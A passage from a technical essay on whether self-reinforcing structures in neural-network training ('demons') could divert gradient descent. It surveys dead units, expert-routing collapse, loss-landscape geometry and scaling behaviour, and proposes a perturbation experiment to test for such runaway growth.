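If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every example, the unit receives no gradient, so gradient descent on the loss doesn't change its incoming weights and the unit stays inactive. Weight decay doesn't reactivate the unit if it shrinks all of these weights and the unit's bias by the same factor, because a negative input then moves closer to zero but stays negative. Changes in earlier layers or in the data can reactivate the unit.

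Dead units contribute to *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn new tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits in a long sequence of tasks, with the pixels scrambled in a new order for each task. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units had died after 800 tasks, an average of about one unit in 3,200 per task, which is too few to notice on any one task. Methods that kept units alive greatly reduced the loss of plasticity, which suggests that dead units are one of its causes.

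A dead unit persists because it has no effect on the output, much as the silent layers did in Pope's constructed network. It doesn't grow, spread or take anything from other units, so this is a trap without a self-reinforcing loop. The same is true of an expert that receives no tokens. The loop in expert routing involves the favoured experts, and the neglected ones are a by-product.

### Growth that stops where the data say

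Self-reinforcement can also serve the objective. Researchers have worked this out exactly for *deep linear networks*, which pass their input through several layers of weights without ReLUs or any other nonlinearity in between. These networks learn a set of features, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) gives the growth of a feature's strength u. For one hidden layer it is

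rate of change of u = 2·u·(s − u)

where s is how strongly the training data support the feature, and time is in units that depend on the step size. The factor u makes the growth self-reinforcing, because a feature's strength is a product of weights in different layers and each weight's slope is proportional to the others. The factor (s − u) stops the growth once the feature is as strong as the data justify.

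*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) found that the time to learn a feature is inversely proportional to s, so the network learns the best-supported features first. But a head start matters more in networks with more layers. With two hidden layers, the growth rate is 3·u^(4/3)·(s − u), and the exponent of u approaches 2 as the number of layers increases. The table compares features with s = 2 and s = 1.

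| Feature | Initial strength | Time to half of final strength, one hidden layer | Time to half of final strength, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support (s = 2) | 0.001 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Weak support (s = 1) | 0.001 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Weak support, with a head start | 0.01 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

With one hidden layer, the better-supported feature develops first even if the other starts out ten times as strong. The same head start in a network with two hidden layers lets the less-supported feature develop first, and at time 4 it is still several times as strong as the other. But both features eventually reach their own values of s, so the early lead does no lasting harm unless training stops too soon.

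The formula assumes that the network's features already line up with those in the data. Networks with random starting weights first need time to align, and deeper ones need longer. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* also simulated a nonlinear network, whose features grew along similar curves.

The tessellating hills have no equivalent of s to limit a splotch's growth. In a network with a fixed target, the data usually provide such a limit, which may be one reason most self-reinforcing growth in training is harmless.

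### Selection for controlling the search

Expert routing and softmax policies satisfy most of the demon argument's premises. The experts or actions differ, they persist from step to step, and their success reinforces itself. They also compete, because more tokens for one expert means fewer for the others, and the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. Secondary selection also requires that the winners succeed because they control the search better.

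In expert routing, the winning experts mostly win by predicting better, so they don't need any special ability to influence the router. Their advantage may come from extra training, and a neglected rival might have become better still, but favouring the current winners makes sense at each step. The same short horizon favoured low mutation rates in Avida.

A closer example is the loop in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026), which studies models that forecast time series. In these models, the experts and the router both take the output of shared layers as input. Once one expert is ahead, gradient descent adjusts the shared layers to suit it, which makes the router favour it even more and changes the conditions under which its rivals compete.

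The proposed remedy is to give the router the raw input instead, which breaks the loop without changing anything else. Routing stayed spread across the experts in all 54 configurations tested. The accompanying proof doesn't rule out every collapse, because an expert that was better on all inputs would still take over. The experiments therefore used experts with different structures, so that each could be best on some inputs, and this choice may explain part of the result.

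*TriRoute* (2026) reports a related effect in a model with three routers. The first decides how much attention computation each token gets, the second chooses experts, and the third sets numerical precision. If the first collapses early, the other two receive increasingly similar inputs for different tokens and collapse too. The failure spreads through the shared layers, but no router gains at another's expense.

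The loop in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* would count as secondary selection only if experts differed in how strongly they reshape the shared layers and the strongest reshapers displaced experts that predict better. The loop can arise without any such difference if one expert gets ahead, which could happen by luck.

Softmax policies are a closer match in one respect, because an action's probability is its control over what the policy tries next. In the three-action example, the action worth 0.9 kept the one worth 1.0 from taking over for thousands of steps because it started with a higher probability, not because it was better at keeping control.

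In longer tasks, actions could differ in this way. For instance, an action that ends an attempt early prevents the policy from getting experience of later steps. If the policy undervalues those steps, the action could survive because it prevents that experience, even when other actions would earn more reward. This would be a candidate for secondary selection, though hard to distinguish from ordinary lack of exploration.

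The known cases are also a biased sample. Engineers found these loops because tokens per expert, entropy and the number of dead units are easy to measure. A loop among parts of a network without such a metric could go unnoticed, particularly if the loss kept falling.

Selection for steering is probably easiest to test directly in expert routing, because the competing experts are already separate and labelled. At several points in training, one could freeze the shared layers, give every expert the same amount of extra training and record how accurately each predicts. One could also measure how strongly each expert's gradient had been reshaping the shared layers. If this reshaping predicted an expert's later share of tokens better than its potential accuracy did, that would be evidence of selection for steering. If early luck predicted the share better than either, the loop would only show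 that an expert with an early lead tends to keep it.

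## What is known of the loss landscapes of large networks

If parts of a network that nobody monitors formed a self-reinforcing loop, it would have to show up in the shape of the loss landscape or in the path training takes across it. The table compares the tessellating hills with the training of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout the run. Most details of that run come from *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026).

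| | Tessellating hills | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hills | random sine waves added to a steady slope | the architecture and the training text |
| Does one coordinate control a whole pattern? | yes, by construction | partly, since an output weight scales one hidden unit's contribution |
| Noise | a random push on every coordinate | random batches of text |
| Step rule | gradient rescaled to a fixed length | Adam, with a learning rate that rises for 2,000 steps and then falls |
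| Weight decay | none | yes |
| Parameters | 17 | about 7 billion |
| Runs | one | one long run on 4 trillion tokens, then three short ones |

Nobody can write down a formula for OLMo-2's landscape, so the evidence about it is indirect.

### Saddle points

At a point where every slope is zero, the surface can still curve up or down along each direction. The point is a local minimum if the surface curves up along all of them, and a *saddle point* if it curves up along some and down along others.

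Suppose that at a point where the slope is zero, the surface were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others. With two directions, a quarter of these points would be minima. With 17 directions the share would be one in 131,072, and with 100 it would be about one in 10³⁰. Real curvatures aren't independent, but minima are also rare on random surfaces. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) reviewed results from physics showing that the ratio of saddles to minima grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Higher zero-slope points also tend to have more ways down, so the few minima are mostly nearly as low as the lowest point on the surface.

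Dauphin and colleagues checked this on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images, and found the same general pattern. They argued that saddles are the real obstacle because the surface around them is nearly flat. If the surface curves down with strength b, a ball's distance from the saddle grows as e^(bt), so growing a thousandfold takes 6.9/b units of time. This is 6.9 units when b is 1 and 6,900 when b is 0.001. When b is small, the loss seems to stop falling for a long time before it drops. So a quiet phase followed by sudden growth, as in DaemonicSigil's charts, is not by itself evidence of a demon.

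This is a good answer to the fear of closed pits, though not a complete one. Gradient descent doesn't choose among zero-slope points at random. It drifts away from saddles and stays in minima, so rare minima can still catch it. The more reassuring result is the one about height, but it applies to surfaces that look statistically alike everywhere. The hills in the toy grow with distance and its main slope has no bottom, so the toy could trap a ball in 17 dimensions without contradicting the theory. (The re-run with 1,000 side coordinates changed too much else to settle the matter.)

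Counting saddles doesn't address the concern about grooves. The groove in the one-wave landscape halves the ball's progress without any local minimum, and adding a billion other directions would not move its walls.

### Low-loss paths and early commitment

Loss usually rises and then falls along a straight line between two networks trained from different random starts. The *barrier* is the largest rise in loss or error along that line, compared with the two ends. In 2018, researchers found that a curved path with almost no rise can often join two such image classifiers. This is called *mode connectivity*, and it suggests that the networks are not in separate pits of the loss landscape.

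Some of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that in one well-known result on a large image dataset, the two connected networks had both started from the same pretrained model. A low-loss path between two networks also doesn't mean that gradient descent would travel along it, because if the path is level, there is no slope along it to follow.

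In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues studied when a training run settles into one region of the loss landscape. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its data in a different order. Then they measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights.

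When they split the copies at the very start, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. Copies that split later stayed connected, with a rise of under two percentage points:

| Network | Share of training after which copies stay connected |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% |

Copies made late in training have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues also trained two of the networks for a full-length run after the split. This barely changed the results.

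Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise altogether by training both copies on the same data in the same order. The only difference was a small change to one copy's weights. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two copies diverge. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though in some cases more pretraining made a language model less stable.

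So chance events early in a run help decide where it ends, and later ones mostly don't. That fits a ball that enters one of many tracks and stays on it, but it also fits a more mundane explanation based on the order of the hidden units. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections moves a network to a new place in the landscape without changing what it computes. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Two runs can end up with a barrier between them simply because they put the same units in a different order.

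Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow further changes that leave a network's function intact, such as rotating the internal signals and rotating the weights to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) showed that these changes can shrink or remove barriers. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) used only such changes to adjust both networks toward each other. Barriers nearly vanished between language models with 160 million parameters, and were small between models with billions.

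If chance had led each run to a different demon, we would expect barriers to remain after this treatment. Mostly they didn't, which counts against demons that are both surrounded by barriers and different in every run. The result is little evidence about a demon that every run shares. Li and Shen also chose their adjustments to lower the loss between the two models, and such a flexible search can find a low-loss path that most alignments would miss.

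The choice of optimizer also affects which solution training finds. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-2, an older language model, with AdamW and with Muon. AdamW produced weight matrices with a few unusually strong components, while Muon kept the components closer in strength. Low-loss paths still connected the two kinds of network, and the weights changed gradually along them from one kind to the other. However, Zhang and colleagues proved that in a very small network the two optimizers can reach separate regions that no zero-loss path connects, and because both regions have zero loss, the final loss doesn't show which one training reached.

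### Steep walls and the edge of stability

A wall that curves too sharply for the step size can't confine a search. The *sharpness* is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. For plain gradient descent with step size η, the limit on sharpness is 2/η.

Training can work even when the sharpness doesn't stay below this limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an image network trains with a step size of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness climbs for about 2,900 steps until it reaches 200. The network's weights then begin to bounce from side to side, the bounces grow, and the loss rises. Then the sharpness falls below the limit and the bounces die down. This cycle repeats while the loss falls over the long run. Researchers call this training at the *edge of stability*.

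The reason the sharpness falls takes one line of calculus. Near the floor of a valley, the loss from being a distance x off the floor is ½·S·x², where S is the sharpness. Suppose S depends on some other parameter z. The slope along z then includes

½·x² × (the rate at which S rises with z)

so descent pushes z toward gentler walls, and the push grows with the square of the bounce. Jitter wore down the penalty gadget in the hand-built networks in the same way.

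To see how the push settles down, take

loss = −a·z + ½·(S₀ + z)·x²

Moving along z lowers the loss but makes the valley steeper. If x bounces quickly, z moves at an average rate of a − ½·(average of x²) and stops when the average of x² reaches 2a. A smaller bounce would let the valley steepen and the bounce grow again, while a larger one would flatten the valley. In a network with more parameters, the search keeps moving in directions that don't change the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues' *central flow* describes this averaged path, and it accurately predicted the long-term course of training for several kinds of network.

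At the edge of stability, steeper walls push the network toward less steep ones. This is the opposite of the feedback in the toy's one-wave landscape, where taller ripples push the ball toward still taller ripples.

DaemonicSigil's code couldn't have shown this correction properly, because it rescales the steps. Apart from noise, a ball that takes gradient steps of length 0.2 can't bounce more than about 0.2 from the floor, however steep the walls are, so x² stays below about 0.04 and the push on the sharpness stays small.

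With ordinary step sizes, the groove would still capture the ball, but the ball would eventually escape. In the worked example with ε = 0.1, the groove captures the ball at about y = 5, where the curvature across it is 1. For a step size of 0.2, the curvature limit is 10, which the groove doesn't reach until y = 50. Even then, the correction couldn't hold y in place, because the hills can push back along the groove with a force of at most 0.1 against a forward pull of 1. The bounces would keep growing until the ball jumped the ridge. The correction can break up a groove that gets too sharp, but it doesn't stop a groove from diverting the search while its walls are still gentle.

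It is also less clear how much of this applies to large models. Central flows cover training that uses all the data at every step. Cohen and colleagues cite similar behaviour with random batches but leave the theory for later work. There is no settled explanation of why sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that it rises only under certain conditions, one of which is that it starts below the level at which it would stabilize.

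Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for a large model. Kalra and colleagues instead looked for the smallest step along the current update that would raise the loss, which takes about five or six evaluations of the model. In OLMo-2 7B, their sharpness measure dropped quickly at first and then rose for the rest of training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) likewise reports that language models move from sharp regions to flatter ones early in training.

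The later rise is expected with a falling learning rate, because a smaller step raises the limit. The correction therefore allows increasingly steep walls as a run nears its end. A growing wall would meet the least resistance then, but it would also have the least time left to divert anything.

### The river valley

The best-known picture of language-model training looks a lot like a groove. Wen, Li and colleagues tried to explain an odd loss curve in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024). Some developers hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and cut it quickly at the end. The loss looks disappointing during the constant stretch but falls when the rate drops, often to below what a more gradual schedule achieves.

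Wen and colleagues conjecture that the landscape is a valley with steep sides and a river along the bottom that runs very gently downhill. With a high learning rate, the network bounces between the hillsides while moving quickly downstream, and lowering the rate lets it settle near the river.

The valley from the first section shows the effect. Its curvature along x₂ is 4. Suppose each slope estimate along x₂ has random error with a standard deviation of 1. At step size η, the bouncing adds on average

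η / [2·(2 − 4η)]

to the loss. That is about 0.031 at η = 0.1 and 0.0026 at η = 0.01. Cutting the step size therefore lowers the loss by nearly 0.029 without any movement along the valley. Until the cut, a search that is making steady progress can look as if it has stalled.

The formal theory assumes that the river follows the flattest direction at every point, that all other directions are clearly steeper, and that the river turns slowly. Wen and colleagues couldn't check these assumptions for a whole network, but they compared checkpoints. The loss along a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant stretch dips and rises again, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. Between two checkpoints from the final stretch, it only falls. They also found the valley in a very simple model trained to predict each word from the previous one. In that model, predictable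 words shaped the river, and words with many possible continuations made the steep hillsides.

Wentworth's ball also ends up rolling down a slight slope between high walls. On this evidence, though, the walls of the river valley come from the unpredictability of language, and they could form without any structure steering the search. The valley does get steeper during training, and some researchers call rising sharpness a "narrowing valley", but the data can also cause that narrowing.

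The river would be a demon in a harmful sense only if there were a region of much lower loss beyond the hills that the network would have reached had the valley not turned it away. Wen and colleagues' experiments don't test for this, because they follow only the valley the network is in.

A network can benefit from leaving its valley during fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues trained OLMo-2 7B further on mixtures of mathematics and its original data. The model did best on a test of school mathematics when it left the region where its original loss was low, which took a high learning rate and little of the original data. It did better on a general knowledge test when it stayed. Improving on the mathematics test isn't the same as finding a lower loss on the original task.

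### What smooth loss curves rule out

Large training runs are quite predictable, which may be the strongest evidence against frequent large stalls. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves and small images, each for the length that makes best use of its computing budget. They subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from each loss curve and rescaled the result so that the final loss and total training both equalled 1.

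The curves for networks of different sizes fell on top of one another. When the learning rate decayed to zero, they differed by less, over much of the run, than repeated runs of a single size normally do. Poor settings, such as using the same learning rate at every size in simple networks, broke the match.

Part of the explanation is simple. Suppose the loss above the floor is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), where t is the amount of training and p the number of parameters. If training grows with model size in the best proportion, the parameter count cancels out. After a fraction x of the run, the rescaled loss is

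(r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1), where r = ν/μ

With both exponents at 0.5, every model's loss should be 1.5 times its final value a quarter of the way through training, and about 1.2 times halfway through.

The curves would not agree so closely if a demon captured some runs and not others. If a run stopped improving at the halfway point, its rescaled curve would already be at 1 there instead of 1.2. If demons captured small models more often than large ones, the curve's shape would depend on model size. Sudden standstills like the one in the toy are therefore probably rare in well-tuned training at these sizes. But Qiu and colleagues' largest model was only about eight times the size of the smallest, and it was far smaller than OLMo-2.

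Matching loss curves would not reveal a stall that happened in every run. Qiu and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable loss from the runs themselves, because nobody knows it independently. If every run ended 0.1 above the loss a better search would have reached, the estimate would also be 0.1 too high, and the curves would match just as well.

A loss curve also wouldn't show a diversion that barely raised the loss. AdamW and Muon produce networks with different weights even where their losses are similar, and Bergal worried about this kind of sideways push. The imbalance between experts in Nemotron 3 Ultra likewise grew for trillions of tokens before the loss began to rise. Developers also roll back or abandon runs that go badly, so published curves overrepresent successful runs.

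### A test for demons in a real network

The missing measurement is whether a structure's strength makes it grow more than the data justify. Testing this requires changing the strength and measuring the effect on growth. Observing that strong structures grow faster isn't enough, since they may be strong because the data support them, in which case they should grow.

The components of a weight matrix would be natural candidates. Each component links one pattern in the layer's input to one in its output, with a measurable strength. The experiment could go like this:

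1. Take a checkpoint from partway through training and choose a component.
2. Make three copies of the network. Strengthen the component by 10% in one copy, weaken it by 10% in another, and leave the third alone.
3. Train all three on the same batches in the same order, and record the component's strength as they go.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with a new data order, a different optimizer and stronger weight decay.

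A useful component should recover from the change, although not immediately. In a deep linear network with one hidden layer, if a component has data support of 1 and its strength is raised from 0.10 to 0.11, the gap between the altered copy and the original grows from 0.010 to about 0.026 in one time unit. After three units the gap has shrunk to 0.002, because both copies are approaching the strength that the data support. Someone who ran only a short experiment would mistake the early growth for a runaway.

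In the one-wave landscape, by contrast, a ball that starts at y = 1.1 is about 0.5 ahead of one that starts at y = 1 after 45 time units, and the gap is still widening. A gap that keeps growing after the component has stopped helping lower the loss would be the sign of a demon.

The variations in step 4 help distinguish between explanations. If the component runs away under one data order but not others, that order was probably responsible. Stronger weight decay should shrink a component more if it lowers the loss only slightly than if the task depends on it. The one-wave calculation also suggests that a runaway may stop abruptly at some level of decay. Switching from AdamW to Muon would show whether the growth depends on how the optimizer distributes its updates.

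To test whether the component is harmful, one could remove it and continue training both the altered network and an untouched copy. If the altered network reliably reaches a lower loss across many data orders, the component was keeping training from finding better solutions. If the component grows back, the task probably needs it. A network has thousands of components, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 out of 10,000 by chance, so any flagged component would need a second test on new branches of the training run.

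Several published experiments contain parts of this. Frankle and colleagues trained copies of a network from the same checkpoint with new data orders, and Kwok and colleagues changed the weights of one copy and kept everything else the same. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) probably comes closest. It disturbed the components that were going to become the strongest, long before they had settled. Larger disturbances led to higher barriers between the finished networks, and the networks' strongest components no longer matched.

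That suggests the early components matter for where a run ends up. It doesn't show that they strengthen themselves, and since Kwok and colleagues could separate two runs by changing a single weight, almost any early disturbance might have had a similar effect. None of these experiments measured whether a component's strength drives its own growth, though someone may have measured this under another name. With small changes, Kwok and colleagues' procedure could measure it. The procedure would alter a chosen component instead of adding random noise, and record that component's strength as well as the distance between the two copies.
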